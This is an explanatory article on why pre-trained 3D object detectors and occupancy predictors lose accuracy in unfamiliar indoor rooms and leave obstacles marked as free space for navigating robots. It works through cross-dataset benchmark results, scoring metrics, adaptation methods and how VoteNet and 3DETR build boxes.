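# Why pre-trained perception models fail in unfamiliar indoor environments

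## How a robot turns sensor data into a map of obstacles

Indoor robot navigation means moving a robot through a building to a goal without hitting walls, furniture or people. To find obstacles, engineers increasingly use a perception model, a learned model that turns the robot's sensor data into a description of its surroundings. The model is usually pre-trained, meaning its developers trained it on existing collections of indoor scenes and the robot's operator uses it in a new place with little or no further training. This avoids having to label the furniture in every building where the robot might work.

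Pre-trained perception models lose accuracy in rooms whose objects, layouts, surfaces or sensors differ from those in the training data, and some of the resulting errors make the robot treat space that contains an obstacle as clear. Tracing one camera frame through a working robot shows how this can happen.

### From camera frame to motion command

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes such a robot, a dog-sized quadruped called the Unitree Go1, which had to cross an 8 by 8 metre room containing four to eight chairs. Its RGB-D camera records colour and depth together, with a 70-degree field of view and a range of 1 to 5 metres. The robot has to rely on earlier frames to locate anything nearer than 1 metre.

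The camera supplies a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces it can see. A small computer on the robot's back feeds the points into 3DETR, a 3D object detector from 2021 that outputs a bounding box, a category and a confidence score for each object it finds. The robot then uses the boxes to build a map. Space inside a box is marked as occupied, visible space outside the boxes is marked as free, and space behind a box or beyond the field of view stays unknown.

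The planner may use only the free part of the map. If the goal lies outside it, the planner picks a point on the edge of the free space, weighing the distance to that point against the distance from there to the goal. It also forbids any state that would make a collision unavoidable. The planner then outputs a velocity command, capped at 0.8 metres per second, and replans every second, so the robot can travel up to 0.8 metres on one plan.

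The planner can avoid obstacles reliably only if the map is right. In this design only the boxes mark obstacles, so a depth reading from a chair leg that sticks out of its box does not by itself make that spot occupied. With each new frame, the software keeps a place occupied only if both the old map and the new boxes mark it as occupied, and it adds newly free places to the old free ones, so free space can only grow. Dixit and colleagues chose this rule for boxes that they had first enlarged by a safety margin. It works well for those boxes because the oversized first guesses shrink as the robot sees the furniture from more sides. Without the margin, a chair leg that falls outside its box in one frame stays marked as free even if the box in the next frame covers it.

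### Boxes and voxels

A box can describe an object compactly with six numbers, three for the position of the box's centre and three for its side lengths. Some detectors add an angle of rotation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Free 3D Object Detection via Transformers*, describe the general task as covering every real object in a point cloud with such boxes, each with a score for its category.

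A bounding box discards the object's shape. A table becomes a solid block, including the space under it, and the box around an L-shaped sofa fills in the empty corner. These errors make the robot avoid some usable floor, but they are safe. Objects that get no box are the greater worry. A conventional detector recognizes only a fixed list of categories, and the standard detection test on ScanNet, the most widely used indoor dataset, has 18 of them. *Investigating Domain Gaps for Indoor 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts 529 categories in the dataset's labels. A detector could get a perfect score on the test and still ignore most kinds of objects that people leave on a floor.

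Detectors also discard some of the boxes they produce. Zhao and colleagues drop any box with fewer than five points in it, and where two boxes overlap too much, they keep the one with the higher score. This removes duplicates, but indoor objects do crowd together. A chair pushed under a table, an example Zhao and colleagues give, produces two correct boxes that overlap, and the detector may discard one of them.

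The other common output is an occupancy grid. An occupancy predictor divides the space in front of the camera into small cubes, called voxels, and marks each one as occupied or free, often with a category. In Occ-ScanNet, the usual indoor benchmark for this task, the voxels are 8 centimetres wide. *Monocular Open Vocabulary Occupancy Prediction for Indoor Scenes* (2026) describes the benchmark's grid as 60 by 60 by 36 voxels, covering 4.8 by 4.8 by 2.88 metres. A model must therefore label 129,600 voxels from one colour image, giving each one of 11 categories or the label "empty". Two of the categories, "furniture" and "objects", are catch-alls, so a thing without a category of its own can still be marked as occupied.

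Voxels preserve the empty space under the table and in the corner of the sofa. They lose the grouping, since nothing in the grid records which voxels belong to the same chair, and they lose fine detail: a leg 3 centimetres thick is either enlarged to a full voxel or missing. A voxel grid can also lose the category "unknown". The quadruped's map marks the floor behind a sofa as unknown, and the planner avoids it. An occupancy predictor fills in hidden voxels too, so a planner that treats its predictions as measurements will drive through space the model has only guessed is free. Dixit and colleagues point out that many such models attach a confidence to each point in space, so an engineer can set the threshold above which a point counts as occupied. Lowering the threshold makes obstacles thicker and leaves less free floor.

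### The rooms behind the models

Four datasets recur throughout this field. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *ScanNet*, had 20 people scan rooms in several countries over roughly a month, each using an iPad with a depth sensor attached. Software merged each video into a 3D model of the room, and more than 500 crowd workers labelled 36,213 objects. Song, Lichtenberg and Xiao (2015), in *SUN RGB-D*, collected single RGB-D images from four different sensors. A single image shows only the near side of things, so the point clouds have large holes. (The paper counts 64,595 3D boxes, the project's web page 58,657.)

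The rooms in 3D-FRONT are synthetic. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *3D-FRONT*, started with professional floor plans, used a recommender system to choose furniture in matching styles, and ran an optimiser to separate overlapping beds and nightstands. Replica is much smaller but far more faithful to real rooms. Straub, Whelan and colleagues (2019), in *The Replica Dataset*, built it with a custom camera rig and marked the mirrors and glass by hand. Six of its 18 scenes show the same flat with the furniture rearranged. Researchers often use only part of Replica as a test set. For example, *OpenLex3D* (2025), a benchmark for models that take category names as free text, uses eight scenes.

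| Dataset | Source | Size | Training / test scenes in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | Video scans of real rooms | 1,513 scans of 707 spaces | 1,201 / 312 |
| SUN RGB-D | Single images of real rooms | 10,335 images | 5,073 / 4,828 |
| 3D-FRONT | Synthetic rooms | 18,968 rooms, 13,151 furniture models | 5,080 / 370 |
| Replica | High-fidelity scans of real rooms | 18 scenes, 35 rooms | not included |

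Dixit and colleagues use the phrase "large pre-trained models", which most readers will know from language models trained on trillions of words. A detector trained on ScanNet learns from 1,201 scans. All 1,513 scans in the dataset cover 34,453 square metres of floor, a little under five football pitches, and that total includes repeat scans of the same room. For such detectors, "pre-trained" means that the training happened in advance and gives very little indication of how much of the world the training data covered.

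Occupancy benchmarks cover far fewer rooms than their sample counts suggest. *Monocular Occupancy Prediction for Scalable Indoor Scenes* (2024) introduced Occ-ScanNet with 45,755 training samples and 19,764 validation samples, compared with 795 and 654 in the earlier NYUv2 benchmark. However, each sample is one view of a ScanNet room, with an average of at least 43 views per scan. A version that groups the views by room has 537 training scenes, according to *Generalizing Visual Geometry Priors to Sparse Gaussian Occupancy Prediction* (2026).

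### How a correct box can leave part of a chair exposed

The basic measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the prediction and the ground truth divided by the total volume they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a predicted box is exactly the size of a chair 0.6 metres wide but sits 0.15 metres to one side. Height and depth match, so the IoU depends only on width. The box and chair overlap by 0.45 metres and together span 0.75 metres, which gives an IoU of 0.6. Indoor benchmarks normally accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.25, or 0.5 in the stricter version, so this box passes both. But a strip of the chair 0.15 metres wide lies outside the box, and the map will show that strip as free floor if the camera can see it.

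A box of the right width *w* shifted by a distance *d* has an IoU of (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*). For the same chair, the IoU falls to 0.25 only when the shift reaches 0.36 metres, which leaves 60 per cent of the chair outside the box.

IoU also cannot tell a dangerous error from a harmless one. Three quite different boxes around this chair get the same score:

| Predicted box | IoU | Chair left outside the box |
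|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m wide, shifted by 0.15 m | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.15 m on one side |
| 1.0 m wide, centred | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 | none |
| 0.36 m wide, centred | 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.12 m on each side |

The reason is that IoU is symmetric, so swapping the predicted and true boxes doesn't change its value. Dixit and colleagues therefore consider it a poor training target for navigation, where the predicted box should contain the real one. They instead fine-tuned their detector with a measure whose main term is the share of the true box that lies outside the predicted one. For the three boxes in the table, that term is 0.25, 0 and 0.4, which is much closer to how a robot's owner would rank them. A second term penalises boxes that are too big, because otherwise a box the size of the room would score best.

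Benchmarks score a detector with a single number, mean average precision (mAP). For each category, the evaluator goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. A box is correct if it reaches the IoU threshold with a real object of that category that hasn't already been matched to an earlier box. After each box, the evaluator calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the categories. The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. The detector of Liu and colleagues reached an mAP of 67.3 on ScanNet at a threshold of 0.25 and 48.9 at 0.5, so many of the boxes that were correct at 0.25 fitted only loosely.

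Occupancy predictors are scored with two versions of IoU. The first compares occupied with free voxels and ignores categories; *SGR-OCC* (2026) uses it to judge overall geometry. The second, mIoU, averages the IoU of each category. *AdaOcc* (2026) lists an earlier predictor, EmbodiedOcc, at 53.95 per cent on the first measure and 45.48 on the second, with 61.9 for sofas, 41.2 for chairs and 33.0 for windows. If the predicted and true volumes are equal in size, an IoU of 54 per cent means that the model found about 70 per cent of the occupied voxels. The test rooms came from the same collection as the training rooms. The first measure is more relevant to collisions, since a sofa labelled as a bed is just as solid. Neither measure distinguishes missing voxels from surplus ones, though some newer benchmarks, including the one in *GEM-Occ* (2026), evaluate free space as a separate state.

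A robot needs to avoid misdetections, which are errors in which part of a real obstacle lies in space that the robot's map marks as free. Dixit and colleagues count a whole run as a misdetection if the marked free space touches the true box of any obstacle at any moment. This measure depends on the worst moment of a run, whereas mAP averages over thousands of boxes, so the shifted box above counts as a success under mAP but as a misdetection here. A misdetection doesn't always lead to a collision, because the robot may never go near the exposed part of the obstacle, but nothing in the map stops the planner from routing the robot through it.

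### Four senses of "unseen"

Papers often say that a model works, or fails, in "unseen" environments. The word covers at least four situations.

The mildest kind of unfamiliar environment is a new room from the same population as the training rooms. ScanNet's 312 test scenes are different rooms from its 1,201 training scenes, but both sets come from the same collection effort and use the same type of sensor and labelling procedure.

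A robot may also meet objects with new shapes. For their trials with the quadruped, Dixit and colleagues picked eight chairs whose shapes had not been used to train or calibrate the perception system. An object's appearance can also be new even when its shape is familiar, because the colour, material or lighting has changed. This matters most for occupancy predictors that take only a colour image as input, but detectors can depend on colour too. The detector that Zhao and colleagues tested receives a colour value for every point.

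The last kind of change is a new sensor or viewpoint. The "cross-sensor bias" that Song and colleagues wanted their dataset to expose is one example. Viewpoints also differ because the point cloud of a ScanNet room combines a whole video taken by someone walking around with a tablet, while a robot has only what its camera has seen so far, from lower down. The robot's route determines the angles from which it sees each chair, so changing the planner changes those angles, an effect called closed-loop distribution shift.

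Real buildings mix all four, and they also differ in layout, which Zhao and colleagues examine separately. An ordinary test split measures only the first, because the test scenes come from the same collection as the training scenes and share their sensor, scanning habits, label list and typical furniture. The test rooms contain individual chairs that no training room had, but those chairs come from the same range of homes and offices, so the score reflects only the novelty normally found within that range. Zhao and colleagues likewise criticize earlier detection research for training and testing within one distribution.

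To learn more, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Dai and colleagues did this in 2017 with a simpler task, naming an object already cut out of its scene. A classifier trained on SceneNN, a smaller collection of about 100 scans, correctly named 69.8 per cent of SceneNN's test objects and 48.2 per cent of ScanNet's. The first figure comes from only 66 objects, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

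## What 3D object detectors lose when the rooms change

Classifying an object already cut out of its scene is easier than finding it in a room. Zhao and colleagues ran the cross-dataset test on a complete 3D object detector, which has to both find and classify objects. For each test dataset, they compared the mAP of a detector trained on other rooms from the same dataset with that of an identical detector trained on a different dataset. The difference measures how much mAP the detector loses in unfamiliar rooms, as far as a second dataset can stand in for a new building.

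The detector was VoteNet, a small network from 2019. It samples points from the cloud, predicts where the centre of each point's object lies, clusters those predictions and outputs boxes for the clusters. Zhao and colleagues gave it 40,000 points per scene and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.25 or more. They scored only categories shared by both datasets in a pair, and left out doors, windows, pictures and very small objects such as phones and knives.

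The study used ScanNet, SUN RGB-D, 3D-FRONT and two synthetic datasets created for it. For the first, ProcTHOR-OD, a program generated 10,000 single rooms in a simulator. It drew each floor plan, then placed the large furniture, then added the objects on walls and tabletops. These rooms contain 238,003 labelled boxes, about eight times as many as ScanNet's 29,035. The second dataset, ProcFront, has the same rooms with different furniture.

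| Training data → test data | mAP, trained on the test dataset | mAP, trained on the other dataset | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet → SUN RGB-D | 45.70 | 23.56 | 48% |
| ProcTHOR-OD → ScanNet | 46.31 | 18.92 | 59% |
| 3D-FRONT → ScanNet | 48.08 | 12.58 | 74% |
| 3D-FRONT → SUN RGB-D | 45.52 | 9.87 | 78% |

The detector's score fell by almost half even with the mildest of these changes, from one collection of real rooms to another. Zhao and colleagues interpret that pair of datasets as a test of point cloud quality, because SUN RGB-D's scenes are much less complete than ScanNet's. Training on synthetic rooms lowered the score further, and the worst result came from training on synthetic rooms and testing on incomplete real scenes.

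Training on the computer-generated rooms gave better results on ScanNet than training on the professionally designed ones in 3D-FRONT, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data. Part of the 6.3-point lead comes from averaging over different categories. The ProcTHOR-OD score covers eight categories, while the 3D-FRONT score covers ten, including bookshelves and nightstands, which lower its average. Over the eight shared categories, 3D-FRONT scores 14.0 and the lead is 4.9 points. The two training sets also differ in furniture and layout, so it isn't clear how much of that lead is due to the amount of data.

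### Which objects disappear

The averages hide large differences between kinds of furniture. Each cell below gives the average precision for the detector trained on the test dataset, then for the one trained on a different dataset.

| Category | ScanNet → SUN RGB-D | 3D-FRONT → ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 71.5 → 38.5 | 65.96 → 38.92 |
| Sofa | 63.8 → 42.3 | 73.57 → 35.93 |
| Bed | 82.1 → 58.7 | 77.21 → 12.73 |
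| Desk | 24.7 → 11.7 | 57.22 → 6.82 |
| Lamp | 33.0 → 7.6 | 12.70 → 0.55 |
| Cabinet | 8.3 → 1.9 | 21.63 → 0.78 |

Chairs kept more than half their score in both cases. Scores for cabinets and lamps fell almost to zero, though the detector was poor at cabinets even in familiar rooms. Scores for beds held up well between the two real datasets but fell sharply when the training beds were synthetic.

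A robot might avoid cabinets even when its detector scores near zero on them, because a well-placed box labelled "shelf" counts as an error but would still lead a planner to steer around the cabinet. Measuring how many objects get no usable box requires ignoring the categories. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) describes such a test. VoteNet was trained only to separate objects from background, using the ten most common categories in the training dataset, and scored on its recall over all labelled objects at an IoU of 0.25. On SUN RGB-D, recall was 68.3 per cent after training on SUN RGB-D itself and 34.8 per cent after training on ScanNet.

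So mislabelling can't be the whole explanation, since VoteNet missed about half of the objects it could find in familiar scenes even when any label was accepted. Some of that loss may come from the choice of training categories, because the ten most common kinds of object may differ between ScanNet and SUN RGB-D.

### New layouts and new furniture

Two real datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a detector perform worse. Zhao and colleagues built ProcFront to separate two of these differences. They kept the rooms and bounding boxes of ProcTHOR-OD but replaced the object in each box with a 3D-FRONT furniture model of similar dimensions, scaled and rotated to fit.

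When a detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD is tested on ProcFront, the furniture is new but the layouts are familiar. The detector scored 25.92, against 54.68 for one trained on ProcFront. To test the effect of layout, Zhao and colleagues trained a detector on ProcFront and tested it on 3D-FRONT, which has the same furniture models arranged by designers. That detector scored 30.42, against 79.52 for one trained on 3D-FRONT.

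(The paper's prose gives different numbers for both tests: a fall from 93.81 to 22.62 for layout and from 73.28 to 25.64 for furniture. The figures above come from its tables. They match the averages of the per-category scores, and they reappear in the paper's table of repairs.)

The furniture test isolates the effect of a single change better than the other test does. The same room generator sets position and size in training and testing, so only the look and shape of the objects differ. That change alone lowered scores from 56.23 to 3.59 for desks and from 85.59 to 33.13 for beds. Sofas dropped less, from 87.13 to 63.28. A robot faces roughly this problem when a building replaces its furniture without moving the walls, although real offices are less tidy than simulated ones.

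Changing the layout appears to lower scores more, by 49 points compared with 29, but two things make that comparison less reliable. The baseline was unusually high, as the detector trained on 3D-FRONT reached 99.99 for beds and 99.27 for sofas. This is probably in part because 3D-FRONT has fewer furniture models than rooms, so the same sofa can appear in both training and test rooms. The furniture also differed slightly, because Zhao and colleagues had stretched the models in ProcFront to fit boxes from another dataset.

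The category scores in the layout test are also odd. The score for beds fell only from 99.99 to 95.53, while the score for lamps fell from 95.52 to 0.28. For TV stands in the 3D-FRONT test rooms, the detector trained on 3D-FRONT scored 0.63, while the one trained on ProcFront scored 21.11. It is hard to see how rearranging a room could cause this. It seems at least as plausible that a category name covers different objects in the two datasets, or that one dataset has very few examples of the category. The layout test still shows that familiar furniture models don't guarantee detection in a differently arranged room, but the 49-point drop is an unreliable estimate of the effect of arrangement alone.

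### How far the loss depends on the experiment

*Syn-to-Real Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Indoor 3D Object Detection* (Wang and Na Zhao, 2024) tested the same detector on two of the same transfers and reported smaller losses. VoteNet trained on 3D-FRONT reached an mAP of 26.5 on ScanNet, compared with 60.9 when trained on ScanNet itself. On SUN RGB-D, the corresponding scores were 19.5 and 54.0. The ScanNet score of 26.5 is more than twice the 12.58 for the same transfer in the 2025 benchmark by Zijing Zhao and others.

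Different category lists don't account for this, because the results also differ over the eight categories that appear in both studies' ScanNet results. Over those eight, the detector trained on 3D-FRONT averaged 32.8 in the earlier study and 15.5 in the later one. It lost 51 per cent of its own-dataset score in the earlier study and 72 per cent in the later one. Beds differ most, at 50.1 and 12.73. Wang and Zhao used 10,515 training scenes, while the benchmark had 5,080, and they kept only rooms with 3 to 20 relevant objects, so the training data differed even though the dataset's name was the same. Both studies found a severe loss, but they don't provide a single percentage for the loss from synthetic training.

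Labelling is another source of uncertainty. ScanNet came without boxes for this task. *Dual-Perspective Knowledge Enrichment for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2024) explains that researchers derive them from the labels on individual points, which gives boxes aligned with the room's axes. SUN RGB-D's annotators instead drew boxes rotated to match each object.

If a sofa 2 metres long and 0.9 metres deep stands at 45 degrees to the walls, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it is 2.05 metres square. That box covers 4.2 square metres of floor and the sofa covers 1.8, so the box's IoU with a tight rotated box is 0.43. A detector that has learned ScanNet's convention perfectly would pass at a threshold of 0.25 and fail at 0.5, even though a robot could use its box safely. Zhao and colleagues used the lower threshold, so this mismatch should have had little effect on their results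 for bulky furniture, but it can matter even at that threshold for long, thin objects.

Category names also vary between datasets. *UniDet3D* (Kolodiazhnyi, Vorontsova and colleagues, 2024) lists the categories of six indoor datasets, and ScanNet's "bookshelf" most resembles "shelf" in one of the others and "bookcase" in another. Zhao and colleagues scored "bookshelf" and "shelf" as separate categories in three of their six transfers. A cross-dataset score therefore includes some disagreement between annotators.

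### Newer detectors

VoteNet is old and weak by current standards. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues list its best mAP on ScanNet as 58.6, compared with 77.4 for V-DETR, published in 2024. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, V-DETR scores 65.0, nearly double VoteNet's 33.5. If better detectors also coped better with new rooms, the benchmark would overstate the risk for anyone building a robot today.

The test that ignores categories included four newer detectors. The table gives their recall on SUN RGB-D as a percentage. Group-Free is Liu and colleagues' detector.

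| Detector | Trained on SUN RGB-D, IoU 0.25 | Trained on ScanNet, IoU 0.25 | Trained on ScanNet, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteNet (2019) | 68.3 | 34.8 | 2.0 |
| Group-Free (2021) | 69.9 | 41.4 | 0.4 |
| FCAF3D (2022) | 86.5 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| TR3D (2023) | 84.8 | 54.6 | 4.5 |
| Uni3DETR (2023) | 82.1 | 51.3 | 6.4 |

The newer detectors find more objects in unfamiliar scenes. FCAF3D trained on a different dataset comes within nine points of VoteNet trained on the dataset used for testing. But the newer detectors also started from higher scores, and all five dropped by 27 to 34 points. Average precision, which also penalizes confident detections of objects that aren't there, fell further, from 62.0 to 17.9 for FCAF3D and from 49.2 to 1.9 for Group-Free.

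The last column is the most worrying for navigation. FCAF3D put a loosely fitting box on 59.3 per cent of the objects and a reasonably tight one on 8.1 per cent. If a box has the same volume as the object and an IoU below 0.5, more than a third of the object sticks out of it. Some of the loose boxes will be too large, like the one around the diagonal sofa. Those do no harm, but recall doesn't distinguish them from boxes that leave part of the object outside.

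Recall fell less in the opposite direction, from SUN RGB-D to ScanNet. FCAF3D's recall fell from 71.3 to 47.7, and Group-Free's only from 40.9 to 39.4. This is partly because the detectors did worse on ScanNet to begin with, since they were trained on ten categories and tested on objects from sixty.

*Uni3DETR* (2023), the paper that introduced the last detector in the table, reports a more encouraging result. The detector scored 50.9 on SUN RGB-D after training on ScanNet, compared with 64.3 after training on SUN RGB-D itself. This 21 per cent loss is less than half of VoteNet's between the same two datasets. Even when trained on ScanNet, the detector beat Cube R-CNN, which uses only colour images and scored 34.7 after training on SUN RGB-D. The advantage of having depth measurements evidently outweighed Cube R-CNN's familiarity with the dataset.

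Yet the same detector's average precision fell from 61.3 to 11.9 in the test without categories. The two experiments share datasets but differ in nearly everything else. *Uni3DETR* follows the scoring rules of the Omni3D benchmark and keeps the category labels, whereas the other test trained the detector on ten categories with the labels removed and then scored it on every object in the room. Removing the labels shouldn't make objects harder to find, so the drop more likely comes from including kinds of object that the detector was never trained to find. A robot in a real corridor also has to detect such objects, so the harsher test is more relevant.

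Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *HyperDet3D*, tested how well three detectors transferred from SUN RGB-D to ScanNet at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They froze each detector's backbone, the part that turns points into features, and fine-tuned the rest on ScanNet, so the test doesn't show how the detectors perform without further training. As the paper describes it, they fine-tuned on ScanNet's validation set, which they also used for scoring. If that description is accurate, the results are too generous.

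After the move between datasets, VoteNet scored 17.1 over the eight categories common to both, Group-Free 35.2 and HyperDet3D, the paper's own design, 43.6. The same detectors trained normally on ScanNet average 60.7, 75.3 and 80.6 over those categories, so HyperDet3D kept 54 per cent of its normal score and VoteNet 28 per cent. For chairs, however, the newer designs kept almost no advantage over VoteNet. The three detectors scored 21.7, 21.3 and 22.7, compared with 67.2, 82.9 and 83.8 when trained normally.

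Given these experiments, VoteNet's exact percentages are a poor guide to how a modern detector would perform, but the experiments give no reason to think that only VoteNet has the problem. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues, who know the newer detectors well, still write that no single indoor dataset can train a model that transfers "without severe loss of quality", so they trained on six datasets together. *WildDet3D* (2026) takes the idea further with a detector that accepts category names as prompts. It scored 48.9 on ScanNet with no ScanNet rooms in its training data, but that figure is an Open Detection Score, so it can't be compared directly with the other results.

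### Winning the accuracy back

An operator who knows where the robot will work can try to adapt the detector to that place. Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, some of which need very little information. The least demanding used the average size of each object category in the target dataset. They also fine-tuned the detector on 10 or 100 labelled scenes from that dataset.

Three other methods need no labels. Virtual scan simulation makes clean synthetic rooms look more like real scans by jittering the points and deleting those that a camera couldn't have captured. In the mean-teacher method, one copy of the detector labels scans from the target dataset and another copy trains on those labels. The first copy is gradually updated to follow the second. Reliable voting filters these labels by comparing each labelled object with the most similar objects in the original training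 data and discarding the label if their categories disagree.

| Training data → test data | No repair | Object sizes | 10 scenes | 100 scenes | Best method without labels | Full training on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-OD → ScanNet | 18.90 | 18.92 | 17.47 | 33.86 | 20.89 | 46.31 |
| 3D-FRONT → ScanNet | 12.58 | 13.53 | 14.05 | 25.83 | 16.72 | 48.08 |
| 3D-FRONT → SUN RGB-D | 9.87 | 9.92 | 10.39 | 10.54 | 10.61 | 45.53 |
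| ScanNet → SUN RGB-D | 23.56 | 25.56 | 24.05 | 24.58 | 25.26 | 45.70 |
| ProcFront → 3D-FRONT | 30.42 | 32.43 | 32.56 | 37.01 | 32.74 | 79.52 |
| ProcTHOR-OD → ProcFront | 25.92 | 28.27 | 27.00 | 29.23 | 27.78 | 54.68 |

Ten labelled scenes barely helped. The paper's text reports a slight improvement in every case, but its table shows a drop from 18.90 to 17.47 for the detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD and tested on ScanNet. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting score as 18.92, and with that figure the tiny gain from object sizes in the same row also disappears. Reliable voting does not always improve on the plain mean teacher, although the text reports that it does. Between ScanNet and SUN RGB-D, it scored 24.92 and the mean teacher scored 25.25.

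On ScanNet, 100 labelled scenes closed 55 per cent of the gap for the detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD and 37 per cent for the one trained on 3D-FRONT. On SUN RGB-D they closed less than 5 per cent, and the detector trained on ScanNet improved more when given the average object sizes than when given 100 labelled scenes. One reason may be that a ScanNet scene is a whole room with about 19 labelled objects, while a SUN RGB-D scene is a single view with five or six. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because 100 ProcFront rooms closed only 12 per cent of the gap, even though each holds about 24 objects.

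The methods without labels closed at most 12 per cent of any gap in this benchmark. Simulated scanning lowered the layout result from 30.42 to 28.15 when the test rooms were also clean and synthetic.

Wang and Zhao improved the scores much more with a more elaborate method. They scattered extra furniture through the synthetic rooms, favouring rare categories, and simulated the scanning. Then they trained the detector on its own labels for the target scans, with a separate confidence threshold for each category, while penalizing it for producing features that revealed which dataset a scene came from. This raised the score on ScanNet from 26.5 to 42.9 and on SUN RGB-D from 19.5 to 37.3, closing about half of the gap in each case. The score for cabinets on ScanNet rose from 2.1 to 12.2, still far below the 32.0 of a detector trained on ScanNet.

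All of that required point clouds from the target dataset in advance, though they didn't need labels. Adapting a detector with labelled rooms takes more work. At ScanNet's average number of boxes per room, labelling 100 rooms means drawing about 1,900 boxes. The better of the two detectors that Zhao and colleagues adapted this way still scored 12 points lower than one trained on ScanNet from the start.

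## Why unfamiliar objects get wrong boxes or none

A depth camera measures only surfaces, so a 3D object detector has to infer where an object's middle is, how far the object extends out of sight, and whether the measured points belong to an object at all. It learns to make these inferences from labelled furniture. VoteNet and 3DETR (the detector on the quadruped described earlier) divide these inferences up differently, but both can get them wrong when a new object is built differently from the labelled ones.

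### How VoteNet builds a box

Qi, Litany and colleagues (2019) observed in *Deep Hough Voting for 3D Object Detection in Point Clouds* that an object's centre usually lies in empty space, far from any measured point. They therefore had the surface points vote on where the centre is.

A hypothetical tall stool can illustrate each step. It is 0.75 metres high, with a seat 0.35 metres wide and splayed legs that stand 0.55 metres apart at the floor. Its true box is therefore 0.55 by 0.55 by 0.75 metres, with its centre 0.375 metres above the floor. The training rooms contained many chairs but no stools like this one.

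VoteNet first reduces the point cloud to 1,024 seed points, each with 256 numbers describing the surfaces around it. A small network uses those numbers to calculate an offset from the seed to the centre of its object, and the seed's vote is the point where that offset ends. The network learns by comparing these offsets with the true ones on labelled objects. On a chair 0.9 metres high, the seat is about 0.45 metres above the floor, level with the middle of the box, so a seat point needs almost no vertical offset. On the stool, the seat is at the top of the box. If the network treats it like a chair seat, the seat's votes land 0.375 metres too high, though the legs may still produce good votes.

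This learned offset contributes a lot to VoteNet's accuracy. A version without voting scored 45.4 mAP on ScanNet, against 58.6 for the full model. Voting helped most with objects whose surfaces are far from their centres, such as tables and bathtubs, so a wrong offset probably also harms detection of those objects most.

Next, VoteNet picks votes spread across the room and groups each one with all the votes within 0.3 metres. The stool's seat votes and leg votes are 0.375 metres apart, so a group centred on the seat votes leaves out the leg votes. Liu and colleagues argue that real objects are too varied for such grouping rules, which assign some points to the wrong object. Their Group-Free detector instead learns how much each point in the scene should contribute to each object. But it learns these weights from the training objects, and it too lost much of its recall when moved from ScanNet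 to SUN RGB-D.

A second network turns each group of votes into a box. It chooses from a set of size templates, 18 for ScanNet and 10 for SUN RGB-D, then resizes the template and adjusts its centre. Qi and colleagues also rescaled the training scenes at random, but by at most 10 per cent. With only the seat votes, the network might extend the stool's box down to the floor, because most furniture stands on the floor, but take its width from the seat. The box would then be 0.35 metres wide and have an IoU of 0.40 with the true one. It would count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.25, but it would miss a strip 0.1 metres wide on every side, where the stool's feet are.

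Zhao and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by supplying average object sizes, but this raised the mAP by at most 2.4 points. The gain should have been much larger if wrong typical sizes were the main problem. Even the 2.4 points may be chance, because they came in the test where only the furniture models changed and the boxes stayed the same size. Changing the models lowered the mAP by 29 points, which suggests that unfamiliar shape does more damage than unfamiliar size.

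VoteNet also has to draw boxes around objects that the camera sees only in part, and the two main real-world datasets train it to do this differently. SUN RGB-D's annotators drew boxes around whole objects, including the hidden parts. ScanNet's boxes fit tightly around the scanned points, so a chair whose legs are missing from the scan gets what Qi and colleagues call a "floating" box. A detector trained on ScanNet therefore learns to end the box where the points end, which prepares it poorly for use on a robot that sees only the front of a sofa. This may help explain why detectors trained on ScanNet produced so few boxes that closely matched the annotated ones in SUN RGB-D, although SUN RGB-D's use of rotated boxes matters too.

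Even a detector trained on whole-object boxes can misjudge how far a partly hidden object extends. In Qi and colleagues' examples from SUN RGB-D, VoteNet drew a good box around a partly visible sofa but did worse on a very large table that was almost entirely out of view.

When two boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.25, VoteNet keeps only the higher-scoring one. Suppose the stool's leg votes produce a correct box with a score of 0.55, while the narrow box from the seat votes scores 0.60. Their IoU is 0.40, so VoteNet deletes the correct box. If the robot accepts only boxes that score above 0.70, it discards the narrow one too, and the stool disappears from the map.

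### What 3DETR changes

Misra, Girdhar and Joulin (2021), in *An End-to-End Transformer Model for 3D Object Detection*, removed the voting, grouping and size templates. Their detector, 3DETR, is a transformer, a network that combines information from many inputs using learned weights, called attention. It reduces the scene to 2,048 points, describes each one using its neighbours within 0.2 metres, and then updates each description using all the others.

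3DETR then picks some of those points as queries, spaced as far apart as possible. It uses 256 queries for a ScanNet room and 128 for a SUN RGB-D image. Each query gathers information from the whole scene and proposes one box. In a room 5 metres square and 2.5 metres high, the floor and walls alone cover 75 square metres, so 256 queries would be roughly half a metre apart. A small object might have only one query on it, or none, though a query on a nearby surface can still propose its box.

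For each query, 3DETR calculates an offset to the object's centre and the three side lengths of the box. A query on the stool's seat needs the same downward offset that VoteNet got wrong. No 0.3-metre limit applies, so 3DETR can take the legs into account wherever they are, but only if its learned weights connect them to the seat. It predicts the side lengths without a template, but still learns them from labelled furniture. Many of its boxes are loose even in familiar rooms. On ScanNet, it scored 62.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.25 and 37.5 at 0.5.

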